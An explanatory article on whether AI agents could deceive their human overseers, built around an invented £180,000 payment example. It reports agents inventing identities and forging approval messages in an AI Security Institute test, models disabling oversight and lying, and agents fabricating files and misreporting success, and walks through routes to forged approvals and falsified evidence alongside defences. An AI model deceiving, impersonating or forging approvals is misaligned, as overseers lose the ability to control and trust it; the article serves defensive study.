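# Could an AI agent deceive its human overseers with synthetic media or impersonation?

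## What would it mean for an AI agent to deceive its overseers by impersonation?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools such as email, code or payments. The people who deploy an agent can let it run by itself but require a person's approval for certain steps. An agent deceives its overseers by impersonation when it gets that approval, or makes it look as if approval was given, with a message that seems to come from someone who did not send it. The message may be ordinary text or synthetic media, which means voices, images or video that AI has generated or altered.

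Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers and tells it to clear all invoices by the end of the day. The accounts manager must approve any payment above £50,000. The agent requests £180,000 for a supplier the manager has never heard of, and the manager leaves the request open. That approval is all the agent still needs to finish its task. A few minutes later, it sends the manager a voice message that appears to come from the finance chief, saying that the supplier is fine, the contract is urgent and the money should be released. The agent generated the message with a voice clone, a synthetic voice made to sound like a particular person. The manager believes the message and approves the payment.

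The case is invented, but each part of it corresponds to something that researchers have studied separately.

### Agents, overseers and approval gates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. An agent's tools limit what it can do. Its autonomy is how much it does without asking, which they treat as a separate choice made by developers, so a highly capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. Their five levels follow the role left to the user, who can be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The accounts manager is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot proceed alone, for example because of a missing password, a failure that halts the work, or a consequential action that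 needs a person's sign-off. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

An approval gate blocks an action until a human agrees to it, which gives an agent a possible reason to impersonate someone. An agent that needs the finance chief's approval for a payment has a possible reason to fake that approval, whereas an agent that may pay anyone any sum does not. Gates can also fail without impersonation, since a manager who approves everything by habit will approve a risky request without a fake message from the finance chief. Feng and colleagues list as open problems that disengaged users may rubber-stamp requests, and that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade such users to approve risky actions.

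An overseer here is a person responsible for approving, correcting or stopping what an agent does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight similarly, as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence its operations or effects. Several people may share the job. The user sets the task and perhaps approves steps, an operator runs the service, and security staff watch for odd behaviour and can shut the agent down.

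The same person does not always hold these roles. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, give the example of a mental health chatbot where the patient is the user and somebody else monitors the conversation for signs of danger. In their account, oversight staff also have superiors, whom they report to and take instructions from. The fake message in the example works so well because the finance chief is one of these superiors. An agent that uses the finance chief's name also takes on the authority of someone the overseer is supposed to obey.

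An agent sometimes needs the consent of a third-party gatekeeper, a person outside its own organisation, such as the maintainer who decides which code changes a software project accepts. The best real evidence concerns such a gatekeeper. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test AISI ran in July 2026, in which an agent invented people to press a maintainer into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

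It is unclear how far such a case applies to actual overseers. A maintainer has no authority over the agent, cannot read its logs and may not know that an agent is asking. The accounts manager has that authority and access, knows the request comes from an agent, and can walk down the corridor to the finance chief's office. But an agent inside the company may have read years of the finance chief's email, and the manager may have watched it handle hundreds of invoices without a problem. That familiarity could make the manager easier to fool than a stranger would be.

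### Lying about facts and lying about who is speaking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the AI system's own objectives and actions. This definition is based on the system's outputs and their effects and assumes nothing about whether the system is conscious. One can therefore ask whether an agent deceived its overseer without first settling what, if anything, goes on in its mind.

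Many laboratory examples of deception are lies about facts. In one experiment the report describes, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about doing so when questioned. In the payments example, an equivalent lie would be the agent telling the manager that the supplier has passed a credit check when it has not. The manager can verify that claim by looking up the credit check.

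Impersonation produces a false belief about who sent a message, and the usual checks do not detect it. When the finance chief says "I approve", the statement is itself the authorisation, and it counts only because the finance chief has the authority to give it. If someone else spoke, the approval is void even if the invoice is genuine, the sum correct and the supplier real. Even a careful reading of the paperwork will not show the manager who recorded the voice message.

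Three forms are worth keeping apart, because different checks expose them:

- **A real person's name.** The agent poses as the finance chief. A conversation with the actual finance chief reveals the fraud.
- **A fabricated witness.** The agent invents someone, say an outside auditor, who vouches for its work as if independently. Nobody exists who could deny having sent the message, so the manager has to find out whether the auditor is real.
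- **A forged approval.** The agent produces a false record or message saying that a human has agreed. If the payment system accepts the record, the manager may never see the request.

A false statement can also mislead people about who is making it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a game-playing AI that explained its failure to answer another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. The excuse was false, and it also implied that the AI was human.

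### Whose idea was it?

Three different events could look the same to the manager. A criminal outside the company might clone the finance chief's voice. The company's own agent might clone it to finish its task. Or an outsider might hide instructions in an invoice, hoping the agent will read them as commands (a technique called prompt injection) and send the fake message on the outsider's behalf. Ditz and colleagues allow for this last possibility when they warn that a sufficiently powerful agent could itself become the attacker once someone has successfully attacked it.

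The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between AI systems that someone designs or instructs to undermine human control and misaligned systems, which tend to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of their developers, users or society. It describes misalignment as the more common concern.

A successful deepfake fraud is good evidence that people can mistake a fake for a colleague, but it is no evidence that an agent would attempt one unprompted, since a human supplied the motive. A hijacked agent shows what an agent could do with the accounts and tools it holds, but its motive also came from outside. Only cases in which nobody asked for deception can show whether an agent would deceive on its own initiative.

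Who is behind the fake message matters less for the manager's defence, because a call to the finance chief on a number the manager already had would expose it either way. But the company's own agent already has information that a criminal would have to find out, such as that a payment is pending, who must approve it and what might reassure that person. The agent can also time its message to the manager's hesitation.

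### Means, access and propensity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems need sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The same three factors apply to a far smaller event, such as an agent tricking a manager into releasing one payment. The agent needs all three: the means to make a convincing fake, access to a channel that reaches the overseer, and a propensity to use them to deceive.

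**Means.** Evidence on means comes from experiments in which people try to tell synthetic voices or faces from real ones, from trials of AI persuasion, and from actual frauds. Most of it was gathered with humans directing the AI, but that matters little here because whether a listener believes a voice doesn't depend on who directed the AI. On machine checks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated in February that models could not reliably pass the identity verification needed to rent cloud computing. That result covers models from 2025 at the latest, and it has little bearing on whether a busy colleague would believe a voice message.

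**Access.** The same report distinguishes a system's access, meaning the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, meaning what it is authorised to do, such as send messages or start transactions. An agent may be able to clone a voice but have no way to place a call, or it may be able to send email only from an address that identifies it as an agent. An agent that has the password to the finance chief's mailbox can impersonate the chief without cloning a voice. Feng and colleagues point out that agents at the approver level raise security concerns because they store credentials such as passwords.

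Evidence on access comes from inspecting a particular system to see which accounts the agent can use, which sender names it can set, and whether it can write to the channel the finance chief normally uses to reach the manager. The answers will vary between companies, and there is probably no useful general figure for how many agents have the access they would need.

**Propensity** is how readily a model does something unprompted, as distinct from whether it can. It is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can place agents in simulated situations where deception would help and count how often it occurs, or they can study incidents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 empirical studies of this kind, covering eight properties that included strategic deception and persuasion. The ratings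 assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered that property's full scope, and produced results likely to hold in real deployment.

Uuk and colleagues rated both strategic deception and persuasion "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence base, with seven assessments, but many of the warning signs came from artificial settings, and no study of any property scored high on whether its results would carry over to the real world. They concede that their selection probably favours striking positive results, since null results attract less attention. On the other hand, the systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

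They add that responsible testers may be unable to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties. This is especially difficult for impersonation, because a fully realistic test has to target a real, unsuspecting person. Simulations avoid this problem, but they are open to the objection that the agent was only playing along with a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that objection. In simulated replications of the AISI evaluation, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model's stated belief that it is in a test is therefore a weak reason to discount its behaviour.

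### What an overseer needs in order to be effective

Whether a fake message defeats oversight also depends on the overseer. Ditz and colleagues use four requirements for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The requirements are based on the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risk. A person can do that reliably only if some available action would avert the risk and they know it is needed, are able to carry it out, and want to.

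| Requirement | What it means | An example of its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects | A stop button that does not work |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the situation to see what to do and when | A reviewer who cannot recognise a faulty output |
| Self-control | The overseer can decide on any course of action open to them and follow it through | A supervisor of self-driving vehicles whose mind wanders because the job is so dull |
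| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to do the job properly | A racist who uses the override in a university admissions system to mark down applicants of colour |

Sterz and colleagues regard effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague because what is sufficient differs between, say, a factory robot and an admissions system. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If that is right, a thoroughly deceived accounts manager is neither an effective overseer of the payment nor morally responsible for letting it through. One could object that a manager who had an easy way to check but didn't use it knew enough to be responsible for not checking.

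In the payments example, impersonation undermines the manager's epistemic access. The manager has the power to refuse, has full use of their faculties and wants to protect the company, but is wrong about who has spoken. Fitting intentions don't prevent this deception and may even help it, because a conscientious employee does what the finance chief asks.

The same fake superior could threaten the overseer as easily as reassure them. A threat would also undermine self-control because, as Ditz and colleagues observe, someone else then steers the overseer's actions. An urgent message can limit what the overseer knows. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that reduce epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power.

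When Ditz and colleagues discuss false identities, they mainly mean a different situation, in which someone obtains the overseer's login details and acts in the overseer's name. They note that an agent with poorly secured tools might do this too. They count it as an attack on self-control because the overseer no longer controls the actions that the system records as theirs. This classification is debatable, since the real overseer can still reach a decision and act on it, as the definition of self-control requires. The payment goes out regardless, which looks more like a loss of causal power. The practical difference between the two situations matters more than the label. Training might help a manager recognise a cloned voice, but it doesn't help when an agent approves the payment with the manager's own credentials, because nobody asks the manager to approve it.

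## How could a false message turn into an approved action?

In the payments example, the £180,000 leaves the company as soon as the payment system has a record that the accounts manager approved it. Normally the manager creates that record after reading the invoice and perhaps talking to colleagues. The agent can introduce a false message at several points. It can pose to the manager as a superior or colleague, pose to the payment system as the manager, invent an outsider who vouches for the supplier, or falsify the documents and logs the manager relies on.

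### Four routes to an approval

To pose as the finance chief, the agent needs a channel where the manager expects to hear from the chief, a message that sounds like the chief, and a request the chief might plausibly make. It also needs the real chief not to expose the deception before the money is sent. Criminals met all these conditions in 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent them money after a video call with faked colleagues. The last condition is probably the hardest for an agent to meet, because the real chief may call the manager about something else that afternoon and the supplier may come up.

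A forged approval can work without persuading anyone if it passes the payment system's check. That check may be for a valid login, an entry in a database or, where a second AI agent carries out the payments, a sentence in a message. According to Simon Willison's weblog, the agent in AISI's test left a fake bot message to tell the next AI agent that its code change had been approved. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes spoofed messages between agents in its ten main security risks for agentic applications. The manager may find an approval they don't remember giving only after the money has gone. A system can prevent many forgeries by requiring a signed approval, which records a person's consent to one exact action with a cryptographic key that the agent cannot use.

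If the agent invents a witness, there is no real person to deny the message, but the manager also has no prior reason to trust the witness. The manager has to believe that the outside auditor exists, knows something about the supplier and has no connection with the agent. Even then, the auditor has no authority to approve the action, and the manager can still refuse, as the maintainer did in AISI's test. A company can prevent most of these deceptions by allowing only people on a fixed list to vouch for a supplier.

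An agent that falsifies evidence also leaves the decision to the manager, but it changes what the manager sees. It might supply a made-up credit report or a log that omits a failed check. The record is also an impersonation if it seems to come from a bank or monitoring system that did not produce it. The false record has to agree with every other record the manager might consult, which gets harder with each record the agent cannot alter.

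An agent may not need any of these routes, since it can give a misleading explanation in its own name. OWASP also lists cases in which confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions.

### Oversight as an IT system

Ditz and colleagues treat human oversight as if it were a software application and look for its weaknesses with threat modelling, a standard security method in which analysts draw the system, mark what needs protection and list the ways an attacker could reach it. Their diagram has six parts. Users send inputs to the AI system and get outputs back. The AI system sends data about its operation to the oversight staff, who can intervene in it, and a separate IT system helps the staff interpret that data. Superiors send the staff instructions and receive reports, and an external advisory board sends guidelines.

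Privilege boundaries separate these parts. In ordinary software, a person or program beyond such a boundary has more rights, for instance to change data. Ditz and colleagues add the right to intervene, so the AI system ranks below the oversight staff, who rank below their superiors. The manager therefore judges a request from the agent, which ranks lower, but receives a message in the finance chief's name as an instruction from a superior.

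They look for threats using STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six kinds of attack. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | What Ditz and colleagues mean by it | A possible case in the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone's credentials without permission, to act under a false identity | The agent logs in as the manager and approves its own request |
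| Tampering | Maliciously changing stored data, a system's behaviour or messages in transit | The agent alters the supplier's details in the file the manager reviews |
| Repudiation | Performing prohibited operations, helped by poor tracking of who did what | The agent removes the log entry for an approval it forged |
| Information disclosure | Reading files or messages without permission | The agent reads the finance chief's private mail |
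| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its legitimate users | The manager cannot open the screen that stops a payment |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond those the system granted | The agent acquires the right to raise the £50,000 limit |

The paper's discussion of spoofing deals mainly with stolen staff logins. In its worked example, an AI system at an eye clinic suggests diagnoses from retinal scans, and doctors oversee it. Attackers email a doctor, posing as the clinic's IT support, and obtain the password for remote access.

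An AI agent could obtain such a password from inside the application, for example through a poorly secured server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Ditz and colleagues hold that this attack damages the system's integrity but not the confidentiality of the credentials, since nothing leaves the application. That seems to understate the harm, because the manager's password is supposed to be secret from the agent too, and an agent that has it can also approve the next payment.

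In their account of repudiation, an agent with write access to the log files could hide a forbidden operation, and staff would no longer understand what the system had done. A company that relies on its logs to discover forged approvals therefore needs logs that the agent cannot change.

This analysis does not cover an attack like the finance chief's voice message. Ditz and colleagues list superiors and the advisory board among the parts that spoofing can affect, and they recommend training staff to recognise phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other access) and impersonation of authority figures. But the spoofing attacks they work through all target a login. They mention phishing by email, text message and phone call, but not cloned voices or faked video.

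Ditz and colleagues suggest training, encryption and intrusion detection against spoofing. Encryption stops an outsider from reading or changing a message in transit, but a false message that the agent sends from its own account arrives encrypted like any other. Intrusion detection mainly looks for break-ins, and an agent using the tools its company gave it may not look like an intruder. Training depends on the manager noticing something wrong with a fake voice that may be very convincing. Ditz and colleagues call their list a minimal set, and a company that uses it should add a way to confirm who sent an instruction.

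### The diamond in the vault

A manager who verifies every sender's identity can still approve the wrong payment if the evidence for it is false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. For each possible plan, the system predicts what a camera would show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only by the video. They would therefore give a good rating both to a plan that stops a thief and to one in which the diamond disappears but a doctored camera still shows it in place.

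Nobody has told this system to deceive anyone, but it selects plans by how the result looks, and tampering with the camera makes the result look good. A payment agent could similarly learn to produce false evidence if its developers trained it on whether managers approved its requests, since a tidy false file would earn the same approval as a true one.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors, such as cameras, but they are not satisfied with relying on them. A sufficiently sophisticated system might fool every sensor, and they regard it as dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. They want a method that works even in the worst case. A company can benefit from a weaker safeguard, and even one record outside the agent's reach, such as the bank's own, is much better than none.

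Their preferred solution is to ask the system itself. If it can predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the tampering, it must contain information about the tampering. Developers could train it to answer questions in simple cases where people know the truth, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. But the system could score perfectly in training either by reporting what it has worked out about the diamond or by reporting what a person watching the video would believe. These answers differ only when the video fools the person, which is when an honest answer is needed.

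In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, developers train a weather reporter. They can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but have no measurement of whether the sun was shining. The theorem concerns idealised agents that act optimally under any change in their environment, and it does not establish how often such training would go wrong in practice.

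Developers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout that can identify the answer a model recognises as correct even when the model gives a different one. The researchers then successfully trained a model to evade the readout, so the method is useful for auditing only if nobody has trained the model against it.

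### False measurements and false reports

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether measurement tampering can be detected. They define it as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. They built four sets of text examples, one of which turns the vault into short Python programs. In these programs, a list holds a diamond, and a "robber" and a "protector" make changes. Three checks then measure the shininess of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest object, and whether the printed list contains a diamond. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, and altered code makes the shininess and printed-list checks come out right, so all three checks pass although the diamond is gone.

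Another set of stories, written by OpenAI's GPT-4, is closer to the payments example. In these stories, an AI system has a profit target, and an auditor checks the result by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. In one story, the AI system misses its target, forges the bank's website, sends the auditor a deceptive email and fabricates the transaction records. The three checks give little protection if the same system can falsify all of them.

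The detection techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four sets but remained well short of perfect. For the one that worked best on the stories, Roger and colleagues trained a detector to recognise cases where some checks pass and others fail, since this disagreement may be a sign of tampering. A manager can use the same idea without AI, by treating a good credit report combined with a worrying bank record as a reason to stop. The examples were artificial and the researchers created the discrepancies themselves, so the results are evidence of how hard tampering is to detect but don't measure how often AI systems attempt it.

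Later experiments found that some agents produced false evidence without being asked to. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, irrelevant files and documents that did not exist. They counted an agent as deceptive when its final report made the task look more successful than the record of its actions showed. Some agents that could not download a file wrote one themselves and presented it as the download. When the file-reading tool was broken, GPT-4.1 did best but still failed to mention the problem in 27.5% of cases, compared with 97.5% for Kimi K2.

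*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models in simulated everyday apps and compared the models' reports with what they had observed and done. In one task, a user wanted to return a cabinet and have the return-label email forwarded to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent said so. Another wrote its own "return label" as a text file under the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

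Across nine models under various kinds of pressure, the rate of misleading reports ranged from zero in 472 judged runs for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the misleading reports were plain false claims, such as saying that email threads had been deleted when none had, and the rates do not count forged documents separately. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the judge was an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the nine tested. But the return label is a real, though trivial, case of an agent falsifying evidence, and the user could not have discovered it from the agent's report.

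*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking an agent's claim of success against a fresh assessment of what happened. Comparing the claim with the score already on record is not enough, because a mismatch could come from a grading error rather than a lie. In the payments example, the manager would look up the supplier in the bank's system instead of opening the file the agent attached.

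### Repeated attempts, exposure and a second approver

An agent can try more than once. Suppose that a forged request gets past the manager 2% of the time and that each try is independent of the others. These numbers, and all those that follow, are invented. The chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. A manager who stops 98% of forgeries is therefore a weak safeguard against an agent that can keep asking with little effort.

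Now suppose that each try also carries a 20% chance that somebody recognises the forgery and stops the agent for good. Each try then has a 2% chance of success, a 20% chance of exposure and a 78% chance of a refusal after which the agent can try again. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is exposed, its chance of success is 2 in 22, or about 9%. It would make fewer than five tries on average, so allowing it thousands would hardly raise that chance.

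This benefit depends on exposure ending the series of tries. If a company blocks the fake sender but leaves the agent running, the agent can try again. The agent in AISI's test considered adopting a new identity after someone publicly challenged its code. The 64% figure also assumes that the tries are independent. If 2% of managers believe every such forgery and the rest believe none, 50 tries on the same manager have only a 2% chance of success. An agent that learned from each refusal might do better than 64%.

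A second approver can help even more than exposure does. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that, after AISI published its findings, cybersecurity specialists warned about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. If two approvers each fall for 2% of forgeries, independently of each other, both accept the same forgery only once in 2,500 tries. Over 50 tries without any exposure, the chance that at least one forgery succeeds falls from 64% with one approver to about 2% with two.

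A second approver gives no such gain if both approvers trust the same false source. If both read the same forged credit report, the second may believe it whenever the first does, and the chance stays at 64%. Even if the second believes only half of the forgeries that fool the first, the chance is still about 39%. The second approver should get information from a different source, for example by ringing the bank while the first reads the invoice. If the manager just forwards the agent's file to a colleague with a note that it looks fine, the second signature adds little protection.

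## Can synthetic voices, faces and video pass for real people?

In the payments example, the manager releases £180,000 because a voice message sounds like the finance chief. Current voice clones make that plausible. In one recent experiment, listeners could barely tell clones from recordings of humans, and listeners in two others recognised between 60% and 70% of clones or commercial AI voices as fake. Live video is harder to fake, especially for an agent, which has no face of its own to film.

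### How a voice clone works

A voice-cloning system uses a model trained on recordings of many speakers. The model has learned how voices differ in pitch, accent and rhythm, so it can imitate a new voice from a short sample. The user types text, and the system speaks it in the cloned voice. A related technique, voice conversion, makes one person's speech sound like another's. An agent produces text and has no speech to convert, so it would probably use the first method.

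Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made clones from about four minutes of speech per person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used each speaker's responses to just two prompts. Both teams used an "instant" cloning service from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech. According to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), cloning a voice takes a few seconds of speech. It also reports that clones are easier to understand in noise than the people they imitate, so a noisy line may not make a clone any less clear.

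### Why live fakes are harder

A recorded message is the easiest fake to get right. The agent can generate it several times, keep the best version and send it without having to answer any questions.

On a live call, the system has to recognise what the other person said, compose a reply and turn it into speech, and each step adds delay. If the person interrupts, the system must stop talking and work out how much of its sentence they heard. Unexpected questions are also difficult because, even with a perfect voice, the impersonator needs to know what the finance chief would know. If the manager asked how yesterday's board meeting went, a criminal might be stuck, but an agent that had read the chief's email might be able to answer.

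Delay and interruptions are no longer serious obstacles for voice-only calls. *How to Give Your Self-Hosted AI Agent Inbound Phone Calls*, a guide by Code and Trust on a developer blog, describes a phone mode for the agent software OpenClaw that replies in under a second and copes with interruptions. According to the guide, this mode could not use the agent's other tools until recently, so an agent on a call could not look up details such as those of a board meeting.

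The maker of a pre-rendered video can spend hours on it and discard bad takes, but the video cannot react to anyone. Live face replacement software puts another person's features over the face in each webcam frame while preserving the original face's movements. It then sends the result through a virtual camera, which the meeting program treats as an ordinary webcam. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough for this.

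Researchers recorded 108 live sessions with six volunteers. In 36 sessions the volunteers appeared as themselves, and in 72 they used one of two public face-swap tools to impersonate someone else. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by random instructions such as turning the head or covering an eye. The researchers then scored the video with an existing detector that had not been trained on either tool.

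The researchers measured the detector's performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine example. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector's AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over the random gestures. Swapped sessions also took about a second longer to pass the software's gesture checks.

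Some gestures exposed fakes better than others. Smiling and other expressions made no clear difference. One tool's fakes were harder to detect when volunteers covered part of their face than when they sat still, perhaps because the researchers had turned on a setting that handles hands in front of the face. The test used six volunteers and two tools, so the exact figures may not apply to other people or software, but they suggest that a gesture that exposes one tool may fail against another.

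All of those fakes had a person in front of the camera. An agent has no face for the software to replace, so it would need a system that generates a moving head from a picture and a voice. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) lists several, including VASA-1, a 2024 research system that works in real time. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) published an expert forecast that software would synthesise entire video-call participants live. Some earlier live fakes were easy to spot. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) described a recruiter who became suspicious of a job applicant whose mouth did not match the words and whose face was distorted at the edges.

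### How often people are fooled

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and ran two experiments. In the first, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be AI-generated. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener said this of only 11% of pairs in which two different people had similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything. In the second experiment, 300 other listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

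Lavan and colleagues played 40 human voices and 40 clones to 50 listeners, who called the clones human almost as often as the real voices. The team repeated the experiment with 50 new listeners and added 40 AI voices that did not imitate anyone in particular. Listeners called only 39% of these added voices human, but they still could hardly distinguish the clones from real people. The team had removed breaths and other noises from all the clips, which may have made the human voices sound less human.

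The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game to test 1,768 players on 138 speech systems. Players caught 71% of fakes, about the same as the 73% caught in a 2021 version of the game with much older fakes, but they wrongly rejected 36% of genuine recordings, up from 27%. Fakes from commercial services were the most convincing, and players caught 61% of them.

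For video, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) collected 780 judgements, half of them on deepfakes. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants accepted more than a quarter of the fake videos as real.

| Study | Who judged what | Fakes taken for real | Genuine items taken for fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 listeners, voice clones | 39% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 listeners, voice clones | 58% | 38% |
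| Lavan and colleagues, repeat | 50 listeners, voice clones | 70% | 28% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 players, 138 speech systems | 29% | 36% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 780 judgements, video | 28% | 21% |

The error rates vary partly because the studies used fakes of different quality. Müller and Choong included many older systems whose output is easy to recognize as fake, whereas Lavan and colleagues used only clones from one good commercial service and regenerated any with obvious faults. An agent trying to deceive someone would choose a good tool, so the higher error rates are probably the better guide.

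Earlier research had already found that people detect fakes poorly. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants. Müller and Choong put the overall accuracy in that analysis at 55.5%, and the accuracy for audio, the easiest medium, at 62%. Many of the fakes in those papers are now several generations old. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found 62.2% accuracy for still pictures of faces, even in experiments designed to improve detection.

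People's confidence is not much help in judging whether they are right, either. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 young adults, whose confidence tracked their accuracy for faces but not for voices. A manager who is sure that the finance chief left a voice message may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who has doubts.

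Training seems to help only a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after each clip, improved from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but did not improve their judgements.

### Would it work with a boss's voice?

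Most of these listeners were judging strangers, whereas the manager has probably heard the finance chief speak hundreds of times. Familiarity can help people spot a fake. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), about half the participants failed to recognise a fake when they did not know the speaker or had heard the voice only briefly, compared with 20% when the speaker was famous. That figure might well be higher with current fakes.

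*Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) comes closer to the manager's situation. The researchers cloned a professor's voice and tested several groups, including 17 of the professor's colleagues. The colleagues detected only 27% of the fakes, the same rate as a larger group in which most people did not know the professor. Two other groups detected 55% and 63%. The researchers suggest that students did well because they knew the voice and were motivated, young and active in IT. The evidence is weak because the study tested only one cloned voice and 17 colleagues, but it does show that people can fail to recognise a fake of someone they work with.

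A more recent study, *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. It had 47 participants rate their own and their friend's voice, and 47 strangers rate the same voices. People who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about equally trustworthy, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. This suggests that people notice when a clone gets a familiar voice slightly wrong. The participants weren't trying to detect fakes, so the study didn't measure how many would have been fooled.

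A phone call can remove some of the detail that listeners would notice. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, a review, reports that filtering the sound generally makes familiar voices harder to recognise and that longer recordings make famous voices easier to identify. Ordinary phone lines filter out high and low frequencies, and a message asking for a payment can be short. On video calls, Zoom's compression masks traces of deepfakes in both picture and sound, according to Antipov (2026) in *Ваш начальник* ("Your boss"), published on a Russian security news site.

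Suspicion also affects how easily people are fooled. In most detection studies, people know that some of the clips are fake, and often half are. Ivory and colleagues describe a theory that people normally assume information is authentic until they have a reason to doubt it. The manager isn't listening for a fake, so the deception should be easier than in an experiment. But an urgent request to pay an unknown supplier may itself make the manager suspicious.

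The experiments with strangers' voices are good evidence that a clone can sound human, but they don't measure how often employees would mistake a clone for their boss. There are too few studies of known voices for me to put a number on that. Familiarity probably makes the mistake less common, but probably not enough to make a short phone message safe to trust.

### Can software detect the fakes?

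Detectors often do very well on the test sets that researchers build but much worse on fakes from the internet. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. They ran public detectors on this material and on older test sets. The audio detectors' AUC was on average 48% lower on the 2024 material than on the older sets. One voice detector dropped from a perfect 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

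Commercial detectors did better. The best reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the researchers could not trace a clip's source, they used commercial detectors to help decide whether it was fake. On the other hand, people had often submitted this material because they could not tell whether it was real, so it was harder than average to classify.

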